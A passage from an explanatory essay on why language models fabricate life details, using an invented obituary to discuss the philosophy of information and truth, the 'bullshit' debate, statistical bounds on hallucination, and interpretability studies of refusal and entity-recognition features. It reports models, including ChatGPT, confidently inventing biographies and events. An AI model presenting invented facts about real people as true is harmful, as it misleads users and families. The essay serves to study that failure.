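2. Contradictions have to go, or they would be the most informative statements of all.
3. If every remaining statement counted, true or false, a database would become more informative with each random statement that someone uploaded, even if every second one denied an earlier one. So inconsistent collections have to go too.
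4. Suppose, finally, that a copyist changes a true sentence about when an ancient philosopher died into an equally detailed false one. The amount of content may be the same, but readers have lost information, and only a truth requirement explains the loss.

Situation D is much like the copyist's case. If the family writes in their notes that their father was a machinist for 31 years, and the model writes that he was an electrician for 29, the draft has about as much content as the notes, but the family would still say they had lost something.

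Other philosophers reject the requirement that information be true. Lundgren defends a definition that is neutral about truth, partly because Floridi's allows paradoxical sentences that are information if and only if they are not. *Information and Veridicality* argues that the requirement fails if the concept of information is supposed to help explain human cognition. In the case of the obituary, someone who believes claim 9 might write a letter of condolence to the choir, and the claim's content explains the letter equally well whether or not the claim is true. Both sides may be right about different things, since a psychologist explaining what readers do has a different aim from a fact-checker who wants to know what they have learned.

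Floridi also distinguishes information from informativeness, and a false statement can be more informative than a true one. In the encyclopedia's example, a caterer is preparing for an event with exactly 200 guests. "There will be 201" is false, but it is more useful to the caterer than the true statement "there will be between 100 and 200". An obituary that said a real man worked as a machinist for 31 years, when he had worked for 30, would be useful in the same way.

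The figure of 201 is useful because it is close to the real number, but the specimen's 31 years can't be useful in this way because there is no real career for them to approximate. Hanswick's obituary has plenty of surprisal and semantic content, but its only information by Floridi's definition is claim 11, that Dayton is in Ohio.

### True of a population and of nobody

A large set of generated obituaries could match the statistics of real ones even if no obituary in it is true of anyone. For example, a model might write a thousand obituaries of invented people in which the share of machinists, say 2%, and the distribution of ages at death match those in real American obituaries. It can do this because it can learn how often things occur without recording whom they happened to. Kalai and Vempala define calibration in terms of such frequencies. Roughly, the pieces of information that a calibrated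 model generates with probability z make up a fraction z of naturally occurring text.

A reader who trusts the model's imitation may infer from the sample obituary alone that American obituaries commonly list a birthplace, a job and the surviving relatives, and that a machinist from Dayton is a plausible subject for one. The sample gives no evidence that a man named Hanswick lived, or that any particular machinist sang bass.

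A thousand obituaries support more conclusions, but mainly about the model. If 2% are about machinists, the model's underlying rate is probably between about 1.1% and 2.9%, and ten thousand obituaries would narrow the range to about 1.7% to 2.3%. More samples will not show whether that rate is also right for real people. That requires comparing the output with real records, and anyone who has those records could simply count the machinists in them.

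The match might fail for several reasons. At a low temperature, which favors likely words, the model would probably write about too few people with unusual jobs. Ages and jobs could each have the right distribution but be combined in the wrong proportions, with too many machinists dying at 95. The training text also records obituaries rather than deaths. Families decide whether to publish an obituary and what to leave out, so a perfect imitation would reproduce their choices, including any tendency to mention choir membership more readily than divorce.

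### Lying, fiction and bullshit

A liar asserts something she believes is false and wants her audience to believe it. To lie about Hanswick in situation C, a model would have to believe that he did not sing bass. Having no belief either way would not be enough. A person who knows the text is invented and submits it to a newspaper as a death notice is lying. In situation B, the text is fiction.

That leaves the sincere question in situation C, where the answer looks like an assertion but may have no belief behind it. Many writers have drawn on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit", first published in 1986, which defines bullshit as speech by people who don't care whether it is true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do. Frankfurt called bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth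 than lies are", because a liar rejects the truth but a bullshitter pays no attention to it.

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that "bullshit" suits ChatGPT better than "hallucination", which implies that the program has misperceived something when it perceives nothing. The main argument doesn't depend on whether the program has intentions. Without them it can't intend to convey truths, and any it does have come from its design, and it was designed to produce convincing, humanlike text. That text will often be true, because true sentences are often the likely ones, but it can still be bullshit, since human bullshitters also get many things right.

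They conclude that either way, the program produces text without concern for truth, which they call soft bullshit. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They think ChatGPT may meet this condition if its function of imitating a human speaker counts as an intention.

Their view has a clear advantage when a real Delbert Hanswick happens to fit the obituary, because the match is luck and doesn't make the text more trustworthy. But the same argument applies to "Paris is the capital of France", which many training texts support, and it seems wrong to put that sentence in the same class as the obituary's detail about the choir.

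Fisher accepts the comparison with bullshitting but not the argument for it. If a program has no mental states, she doubts that it can be indifferent to anything or that it is a speaker at all. She proposes a definition that doesn't require mental states, in which a model engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with a statement it has not assessed for truth or falsity.

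This definition separates the four situations quite well. Situation A has no prompt. Situation B is a request for fiction, and Fisher holds that responses to such requests are not candidates for truth. Situation C is a clear case of mindless bullshitting if the model has checked nothing. Situation D is mixed, because the family wants attractive prose as well as facts but would surely expect any statement about their father's life to be factual.

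Fisher also thinks that models can stop bullshitting. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time when the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond, an event she had no reason to think had happened. It described him misstepping at a garden party in 1992 and ending up soaked and smiling. In November the same prompt produced a reply that no such incident was documented. Fisher doesn't claim that the problem had gone away, since other users could still get false accounts. But in her view, a model that checks its text against some source before releasing it is no longer bullshitting, even if the source is poor and the answer turns out to be false.

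Hanswick is a difficult case for this remedy. A search would probably find no record of a fall by John Major, and because the press followed him closely, that would be good evidence that he didn't fall. For Hanswick, finding no record is only weak evidence against the claims. Checking helps here only if the model withholds or flags the claims when a search finds nothing. Fisher's definition covers whether an assessment took place, but not what should follow if it is inconclusive.

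*The Polite Liar* (2025) defends the broader use of "bullshit", arguing that any process that rewards convincing assertions regardless of accuracy produces "bullshit without bullshitter". If that is right, the amount of bullshit should depend on training, and some evidence suggests it does. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of indifference to truth and a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants, and finds that training on human feedback made the problem significantly worse. It also distinguishes four forms of bullshit, and the specimen in situation C would belong under "unverified claims". These results count somewhat against Hicks and colleagues, whose argument treats all of a model's output as soft bullshit and leaves little room for degrees.

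Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds Fisher's reply and two others incomplete. He argues that the original critique has implausible implications and incoherent broader aims, and that its rhetoric does harm in education. The word "bullshit" at least draws attention to how a text was produced, which readers cannot determine from its surprisal and content. An honest obituary of a real machinist could match the specimen word for word, apart from the year the war ended.

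### Inventing lives that the records left out

Historians sometimes have good reasons to imagine part of a life. Saidiya Hartman introduced the term "critical fabulation" in 2008 for storytelling that addresses gaps in archives, especially those left by slavery and its aftermath. She argues that a historian who accepts only well-documented claims repeats the choices of those who decided whose lives were worth recording. Her method stays close to the surviving evidence about a person's circumstances and does not present speculation as fact.

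Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Confabulation*, asked whether language models could help with this work, which is slow because it requires close reading of huge archives. They needed real people who were not already in a model's training data. They started with 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought from the early 1700s to modern times, including interviews, letters and trial transcripts. They compared the documents with the training data of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers publish that data, and removed the 21% that had at least 100 sentence matches. Then they searched the training data for names and, after some filtering by hand, kept 156 people who rarely or never appeared there.

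OpenAI's o3 model turned the documents about each person into a dated timeline, with a median of six events. Three experts in African American studies checked 30 of the timelines. They judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct, but found that only two-thirds of the timelines included the person's most significant events.

In the test, the researchers hid one event in a timeline and gave a model the other events and the date range of the gap. The model then wrote a sentence to fill the gap. Another program measured how similar this sentence was to the real event, and the answer counted as correct if the similarity passed a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using one history student's judgments.

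The best result was 59.7%, from GPT-5-chat with a hint about the type of event, and most models stayed below 50%. The hint usually added between 2 and 10 points. Several prompts designed to encourage hallucination or creativity helped, but one of them lowered scores for nearly every model. The average results also varied with the type of event:

| Type of event | Correct |
|---|---|
| Roles, such as a job or position | 44.8% |
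| Relationships | 41.4% |
| Actions | 37.8% |
| Observations | 36.2% |
| Thoughts, opinions and changes of mind | 24.9% |

These are respectable results for such a hard task, and they show that the surviving parts of a life story can sometimes help narrow guesses about the rest. But they don't measure how often the generated sentences are true. The similarity measure emphasizes the structure of a story, so a sentence with the right kind of event and the wrong town or employer could still count as a match. Sui and colleagues describe the work as preliminary because the results depend heavily on the prompt and cover one language and one cultural tradition. They want future systems to track where each statement came from.

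A historian with a real gap has no hidden event to compare a model's suggestions with, so even if 60% of them were roughly right, the historian couldn't tell which ones from the suggestions alone. They could still be useful as leads. If a model suggests a choir, the historian has a reason to look for the choir's records, and in situation D the family has a question they can probably answer. Sui and colleagues want models to offer several possibilities for a scholar to consider, not a single account. In situation C, the specimen offers only one version of a life, with no surviving evidence behind it and no sign that it is speculative.

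The method also conflicts somewhat with Hartman's purpose. Models tended to fail on the same events, and at least 15 of them missed 38.5% of the events in the study. Sui and colleagues found no obvious explanation in their data. Perhaps models fill gaps with whatever usually happens in a life of that kind. If so, they will do worst on people with unusual lives, who are among those critical fabulation is meant to recover.

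## Why learning to predict text produces invented lives

A model could write only true obituaries by repeating real ones word for word. It writes new ones because pretraining pushes it to match the whole range of obituaries that people write, including those missing from its training data. Kalai and Vempala formalized this in a theorem about how often a base model must produce falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues later extended it to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Both results hold regardless of how the model works inside, and even if every training text is true.

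### Facts that appear once

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts. A model that has learned how numbers work can correctly produce 572 < 120523 even if nobody has written it down, and Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors on such systematic facts. No rule lets the model work out a private person's birthday. Most of Hanswick's details are arbitrary, though anyone who knows that he was born in 1934 can work out roughly when he finished high school.

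How often a model makes errors should depend on how much its training data left out. Statisticians call this the missing mass, the probability that the next text from the same source will state a fact that is absent from the data. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a tiny training set consists of ten birthday notices. Four give Albert Einstein's birthday, three give Abraham Lincoln's, and the other three are for a machinist, a nurse and a farmer who appear once each. Now remove one notice at random. The remaining nine will lack its fact only if it was the machinist's, the nurse's or the farmer's, which has a probability of 3 in 10. The next notice to arrive is in much the same position as the one removed, so about 30% of new notices should be for people the set doesn't cover. In general:

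singleton rate = (facts that appear exactly once) / (training examples)

Kalai and Vempala call this share the monofact rate. The denominator counts examples, not people, so the rate here is 3/10 even though three of the five people appear once. With n examples, the estimate's error is roughly proportional to 1/√n.

Kalai and Vempala give two reasons why even a training set drawn from the whole web may contain many singletons. Developers deliberately remove duplicate texts, and in many kinds of data a constant fraction of items appears exactly once however large the collection grows. Notes of public meetings, for example, contain many unremarkable facts that nobody repeats elsewhere. Death notices for private people are probably similar.

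### From calibration to falsehood

The other ingredient is calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and the frequencies in real text. Matching the frequencies of single words would be too easy. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were calibrated in that sense and still wrote mostly gibberish. Kalai and Vempala therefore require the match for whole pieces of information, regardless of wording. Take all the statements to which a model gives the same probability, and call this group B. The model is calibrated if, for every such group,

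g(y) = p(B) / |B| for each statement y in B

where g is the model's probability, p is the probability in real text, and |B| is the number of statements in the group. This is a weak requirement. A model that gave every conceivable birthday statement an equal chance would satisfy it, and nearly everything it wrote would be false.

With these two ideas the argument is short:

1. Suppose the singleton rate is 20%. Then about 20% of new real text would state facts that are absent from the training data.
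2. A calibrated model must therefore give roughly 20% of its own probability to statements it has not seen.
3. Because the facts are arbitrary, the training data offer no way to tell which unseen statements are true.
4. False statements vastly outnumber true ones, so almost all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

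The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods are plentiful and the training set is large, which leaves the singleton rate and the miscalibration.

The lower bound on the hallucination rate cannot be made much higher. Kalai and Vempala prove this by describing a crude program that memorizes its training facts. The program outputs a random unseen statement with probability equal to the singleton rate, and a random memorized fact otherwise. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its hallucination rate never exceeds the singleton rate.

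The bound also depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about what people had for lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them. Models invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the reason. The theorem also gives no reason for a model to get claim 12 in the specimen wrong, because many texts give 1945 as the end of the Second World War. If a model wrote 1946, the cause would have to be something else, such as an unlucky draw during sampling, a weak model or mistakes in the training text.

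### Judging an obituary and writing one

Kalai and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They show that a model that writes well must also be able to judge well whether an output is valid, so whatever makes validity hard to judge also causes errors in writing.

Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as a judge. It accepts a text if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The test for this judge is an equal mixture of real training text and errors picked uniformly at random. If err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of test items that it misjudges, then

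err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 is easiest to see by taking the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. The text's probability in the test is only half of 1/|E|, because errors make up half of the test. The model is therefore at least twice as likely to write these false texts as the test is to contain them.

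If the test rejects some true texts, the model has given each of them a probability below the threshold. Suppose these rejected texts make up 10% of real text. A calibrated model must then also give about 10% of its probability to texts below the threshold. True texts can take up only a small part of that, at most |V|/|E|, the number of true texts divided by the number of false ones. The rest must go to falsehoods.

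The term δ measures miscalibration at this one threshold, as the difference between how often real text exceeds it and how often the model's output does. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If these two rates differed, the developer could improve the model's predictions just by raising or lowering the probability of everything above the threshold, so training would be incomplete. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 fit this reasoning, since the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after post-training.

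### The birthday calculation

Kalai and colleagues give a more exact bound for arbitrary facts. In their model, each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the answers to other questions. The training data may also contain "I don't know" responses, which don't count toward the singleton rate. A birthday that appears in only one obituary would be a singleton.

With sr for the singleton rate, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the number of wrong answers to each question, any learning method has, with at least 99% probability,

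err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

There is also an efficient method that produces a calibrated model with

err ≤ sr − sr/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

again with at least 99% probability. Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday statements, 20 million of which are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then sr = 0.2, |E| = 364, √N = 10,000 and ln N ≈ 18.4. With no miscalibration, the calculation is:

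| | Lower bound | Achievable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 0.2000 | 0.2000 |
| Term for the number of wrong dates | −0.0055 | −0.0005 |
| Term for the size of the training set | −0.0146 | +0.0013 |
| **Error rate** | **18.0%** | **20.1%** |

So a calibrated model will get at least about 18.0% of birthdays wrong, and some calibrated model gets no more than about 20.1% wrong. The first small correction in the lower bound is 2/364 because each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The achievable rate has a correction because a random guess is right one time in 365.

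The lower bound is useful only with a lot of data. With one million statements and the same singleton rate, it falls to 7.7%, and with 100,000 it is negative and implies nothing. It also applies to the average error rate, with questions weighted by how often they come up in the training data, so questions about Einstein bring the average down. For a man who does not appear in the data, a model that names a date will be wrong 364 times in 365.

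A model could avoid these errors by admitting ignorance, but a base model will do so only about as often as its training text does. Kalai and Vempala point out that a sentence that breaks off with an admission that the writer has no idea is unlikely if the training data contain no such retractions. Real obituaries hardly ever break off after "He was born on" to say that nobody knows. (Why guessing survives post-training is a different matter, which has to do with how developers test and reward their models.)

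### How well the premises fit an obituary

Both papers simplify a great deal, and an obituary departs from the simplified setting in several ways.

Kalai and Vempala allow at most one arbitrary fact per document, whereas the specimen has ten claims about Hanswick alone. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, though they think it would be natural to consider degrees. The choice makes a large difference to the error rate. If each of ten claims has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, only about 11% of obituaries will be entirely correct (0.8 to the power of 10). If a model has either all the facts about a person or none, the errors will occur together and 80% will be entirely correct. The second case is probably more realistic for private people, whose details mostly come from a single notice. Kalai and Vempala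 also concede that models might hallucinate less when a document contains several facts, in which case their bound would not apply.

The assumption that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts holds for only some claims. There are 364 wrong birthdays for each right one, and far more wrong pairs of parents. But a man either sang in a church choir or didn't, and most couples have zero to four children. A model guessing about a real stranger will often get such details right. For questions with exactly one right answer among C choices, Kalai and colleagues replace the factor of 2 with 2 × (1 − 1/C), which equals 1 for a yes-or-no question.

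The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, which is the least troublesome of its assumptions. Families misremember dates and newspapers misprint them, and a model may reproduce those mistakes. They should add to the errors the theorem already predicts, so the lower bound, if anything, understates the error rate of real models.

The most doubtful premise is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Obituaries are full of loose patterns. Hanswick's parents share his surname, and an American woman who married in 1958 is more likely to have been called Joan than Jayden. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker version of the bound in which some unseen statements may be up to r times as likely as the average, but one of the terms they subtract grows in proportion to r. They admit that r becomes prohibitively large if the data include many people who, for example, eat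 the same lunch every day. Such patterns improve guesses about a real person but not about an invented one, because those guesses have no right answer.

### Whether an obituary of nobody is an error

In Kalai and Vempala's model, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text might contain, and every other plausible statement is a hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has "no *semantic* notion of truth". If the source is Wikipedia, any statement Wikipedia might contain counts as a fact.

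The definition has odd results for obituaries. A real machinist's wrong birthplace counts as a fact if a newspaper printed it, while an accurate account of another machinist's life counts as a hallucination if his family never published anything. Kalai and Vempala avoid the first problem by assuming that the training data are true, and they say they could drop this assumption by adding more notation. But someone would then have to supply the list of facts separately.

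A defender of the model could argue that the specimen isn't an error, because the model's task was to learn what obituaries are like and it has done so. A machinist from Dayton with a wife, two children and a place in the choir is just the sort of person who has an obituary. If the source of the training text is the general process by which families write obituaries, rather than the particular people who have died, that process could have produced the specimen, so the specimen would count as a fact under the definition above.

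This reply has some force, but if every well-formed obituary counts as a fact, falsehoods no longer outnumber facts and the theorem predicts nothing. Kalai and colleagues' version has the same limit. When a user asks for a sample obituary, very many responses are valid, so |V|/|E| is large and the lower bound can fall below zero. That seems right, because the user asked for an invented man. The defence fails when the user asks about a particular man, because the obituary must then describe his actual life, not just a plausible one.

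The mathematics therefore can't settle whether an obituary of an invented person is an error, because it assumes a division of texts into valid ones and errors and can only be used to derive how often a model will produce the errors. For an unprompted base model, that division depends largely on what one wants the text for. Kalai and Vempala's position is close to the defender's in one respect, since they expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal is predictive accuracy. They see fabrication as the result of using good prediction to generate text.

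Kalai and colleagues assume that every question has one correct answer besides "I don't know", but if the user made up Hanswick's name, a question about his birthday has none. They also acknowledge that some errors depend on context that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Here, that context includes where the user found the name.

A small experiment by Das and Srivastava shows how easily a test of truth can become a test of genre. They trained simple models, which predict each word from the previous one to six words, on 2,350 short customer reviews. To add what they call a rudimentary notion of truth, they labelled about 900 generated texts by whether each could be a review, and asked four language models a similar question. According to both their labels and each model's answers, the hallucination rate closely followed the share of generated text that was not in the training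 data. The simple models were so crude that much of their new text presumably didn't read like a review. A capable model's new text would, and the specimen would pass the same kind of test for obituaries.

### Avoiding error by writing less

A model that always replies "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that copies random passages from an error-free training set. Kalai and colleagues add the example of a program that answers using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. However, none of these programs predicts new text well, so by the bound they must all be badly calibrated.

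Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination. Das and Srivastava define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Using Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are sparse and equally likely, they prove that any model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Such a model can spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them false, or concentrate it on a few that it has no basis for choosing. Within this framework, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond its training data. It could then reproduce a real machinist's obituary but couldn't write one for a family whose father died last week.

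Computer scientists have studied this conflict between validity and breadth in a more abstract setting. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine an opponent who chooses a language K from a known list of candidates and reveals its strings one at a time. Here a "language" is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical sentences or all true ones. The program must reach a point after which everything it outputs is new and belongs to K. It doesn't have to identify K, and earlier results by Gold and Angluin imply that for most lists it can't. Even so, Kleinberg and Mullainathan found a method that always succeeds, though it gains validity by giving up breadth. Early on, it produces a wide range of strings, some of them invalid, and later its output narrows to an ever smaller part of K.

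Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable if breadth means being able to produce every unseen string in K. If a program had both validity and breadth, its possible outputs and the examples it had received would together make up exactly K. If the program also wrote one token at a time, someone could check whether any given string was among its possible outputs, and so work out which language on the list was K. Gold and Angluin had shown that this is impossible for most lists. On those lists, a model must therefore either hallucinate or leave out some valid strings, a failure researchers call mode collapse.

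The conflict is milder if partial coverage is enough. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, measure breadth as the fraction of K that a program eventually produces, counting along a fixed ordering of K's strings. Their first method guaranteed at least one eighth, according to *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026). Later work raised the guarantee to one half, which *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) describes as the best possible constant. Accepting some errors can also help. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for every combination of breadth and error rate, there is some list of languages for which a program can achieve that combination and nothing stricter. It is still unknown when a higher error rate allows more breadth.

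These theorems fit the genre of obituaries better than they fit facts about private people. They require a list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If an endless series of people could each have any of 365 birthdays, there are too many possible combinations to number, so the guarantee that errors will eventually stop doesn't apply. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a program given examples labelled as invalid, as well as valid ones, can have both validity and breadth for any list that can be numbered. They suggest that feedback in post-training might supply the invalid examples. For the specimen, someone would first have to find out that claims 1 to 10 are invalid.

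### Tests with controlled training data

Researchers outside the large developers can't usually count the singletons in a commercial model's training data, so they experiment with small models and artificial corpora. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They trained the models on true facts about films in a fixed format (actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year) and varied how many of the facts appeared only once. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Hallucination rose less than the singleton rate, which is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose.

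They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by counting each pair of neighboring items in some training examples one extra time, which made the models overconfident about those examples. Upweighting 312 of 5,000 examples, or about 6%, halved hallucination in some cases. The effect was largest when the singleton rate was high, and it vanished as the upweighted share neared 100%, since doubling every count leaves their proportions unchanged.

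Their second set of experiments comes closer to obituaries. Miao and Kearns generated 10,000 biographies of invented people, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and fine-tuned four older models on samples of them. A model's biography counted as correct if its details matched the researchers' records. Statements about people who never existed could therefore be true or false within the experiment, because the researchers had recorded the facts, but no such record exists for Hanswick.

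Results varied with the type of model. For T5-Small, with a singleton rate of 27.65%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucination by about 40%, but accuracy on direct questions stayed about level when it would otherwise have kept improving. For two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, the reduction was only 8–10%, and it appeared only when the repetition came at the start. Repetition at the end made hallucination worse.

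Miao and Kearns think that upweighting works by shifting probability towards facts the model has learned with confidence. If so, the gain in validity comes partly from a loss of breadth. They warn that a model may tend to bring up the repeated facts. A model trained this way on obituaries might write about the same few people too often.

A later study suggests that the size of the effect depends on the setup. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, repeated the bigram experiment almost exactly, with invented facts about who ate what and where. They labelled 2,000 of 25,000 possible statements true and trained on 200 draws from those. Upweighting reduced hallucination only modestly, and not steadily. Adding random noise to the model's counts, which also disturbs calibration, made hallucination worse. Miscalibration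 can lower the error rate only if it moves probability towards true statements, and noise moves some of it towards false ones.

The noise in that experiment stands for differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can influence a model. Ramesh and colleagues found that a model trained this way filled gaps with false statements instead of leaving the details out. They fine-tuned the model GPT-J on new Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For topics in AI, the average share of correct claims was 37.7% without privacy protection, and 33.8% and 31.6% with two increasingly strict settings. The original model, which had not been trained on the new articles, scored 32.9%. The differences are small, and the one for the looser setting was not statistically significant. But a model pretrained from scratch with differential privacy did clearly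 worse than similar models without it. A model trained this way to protect a real machinist's family might still write about him and make false claims.

### When unseen statements are worth guessing

Singletons also have a use. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a scientific discovery is by definition absent from the training data, so it must come from the same missing mass as hallucinations. Under Kalai and Vempala's premise that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, a model would have almost no chance of discovering anything. The paper instead assumes a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible without settling whether they are true, and a much larger region of arbitrary statements beyond it.

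The researchers trained two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and separately to propose edits to DNA sequences. In the chemistry task, a singleton was a combination of elements that appeared in only one training example. The researchers varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% while keeping the number of examples fixed, then tested the models on materials that a database first listed after the training snapshot. They counted an answer as a discovery only if it exactly matched the recorded material.

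Discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate in both fields and for both models. The trend persisted when the researchers held the variety of chemical combinations constant, so variety alone doesn't explain it. Training on the same examples three or five times eliminated the trend and increased calibration error at high singleton rates. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same snapshot as its training data, both discoveries and hallucinations increased with the singleton rate.

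The researchers also derive the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations. If the unseen statements that a model makes on the frontier have an average probability γ of being true, it can expect γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each hallucination, or one for one at γ = 1/2. Chemistry has rules that can raise γ, but there are few comparable rules about private lives. For a real man about whom the model has no data, a guessed birthday has γ = 1/365, or one correct guess for every 364 wrong ones. With the made-up odds used earlier for a man like Hanswick, guessing that he was born in Dayton would be right once for every 63 wrong guesses, and guessing that he had two children would be right once for every three wrong guesses.

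## When a model invents a life instead of saying it does not know

When a user asks a chatbot who Delbert Hanswick was, as in situation C, it can say that it doesn't know, because post-training usually includes examples of declining to answer. Models differ widely in how often they do this. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about little-known people. Some often answered that the person was unknown, while others always wrote a confident biography.

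A model might invent a life because it has no internal signal that the name is unfamiliar, or because it has one but the signal has too little influence on what it writes.

### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for entity recognition, an internal signal of whether a model has facts about a named person or thing. They had Google's open Gemma 2 models complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. The entities came from the database Wikidata, so even the unknown ones were real.

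A model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, 2,304 of them in the smaller Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates this list, x, as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here each d is a direction, each a is its activation (zero for most texts), and b is a constant. Ferrando and colleagues read the activations at the last token of each name and scored every direction:

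separation score = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

They also computed the reverse score, to find directions for known names. A few directions separated known names from unknown ones for all four kinds of entity, and the best were in the middle layers. One direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men", and another on Michael Jordan and *12 Angry Men*.

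To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers steered the model by adding a multiple of one direction to its internal numbers while it ran. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. It declined to answer nearly every time when they added the unknown-name direction. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals slightly. For example, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer with the known-name direction added. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

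The researchers found the directions in the base model, although refusals come from post-training. They infer that post-training repurposed an existing signal. If so, a base model that writes the specimen in situation A may well have an internal signal that "Hanswick" is unfamiliar, but it has not been trained to stop when that signal appears.

The signal also affects how a model retrieves facts. Certain attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, extract facts about a name. These heads paid less attention to unknown names, and steering the model towards "unknown" reduced their attention even to known names. Gemma 2 2B was less reliable when the researchers asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, leaning towards "yes" even for entities it had failed on.

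### A default refusal and what suppresses it

Researchers who traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, in 2025 found that refusal seems to be the default. Their account has four steps:

1. The chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A person's name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the first group.
3. If the model has facts about the person, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups.
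4. With the refusal suppressed, the model gives an answer.

The researchers used Michael Batkin as their example of an unfamiliar name. Outside the chat format, when given an unfinished sentence about the sport he plays, Haiku filled in "pickleball". In the chat format, it responded with an apology that it could find no record of him. For Michael Jordan, the familiarity features suppressed the refusal and Haiku answered "basketball". When the researchers boosted those features in the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

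A half-familiar name can lead a model to make up an answer, because the model can recognize a person without having the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Some familiarity features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without this intervention, to name a paper by a less well-known researcher.

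A similar process could produce an invented obituary. Suppose a real Delbert Hanswick coached a college team, and his name appears in a few hundred match reports that never mention his family. When a user asks for his life story, the name is familiar enough to weaken the model's default refusal, so it starts with a correct sentence about his coaching. A life story usually also includes a birthplace and a wife. The model is now unlikely to stop and say it does not know, so it fills in a common place and name, and each detail makes the next more specific. This sequence is a hypothesis, since the experiments used short questions about sports and papers, not biographies.

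The interventions on Haiku are causal evidence, but the evidence is incomplete. Boosting the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the researchers generally had to intervene at strengths well above the features' ordinary values.

### Whether models rely on the signal

Steering can show that a direction is able to control an answer without showing that the model normally uses it. Che and Li (2026) tested this distinction in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, using the directions that Ferrando and colleagues published. They reproduced the original effect in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, where steering raised refusals on 400 questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But steering had pushed the activation beyond any value they observed on unedited questions. When they set it to a high but natural value, refusals rose by only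 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

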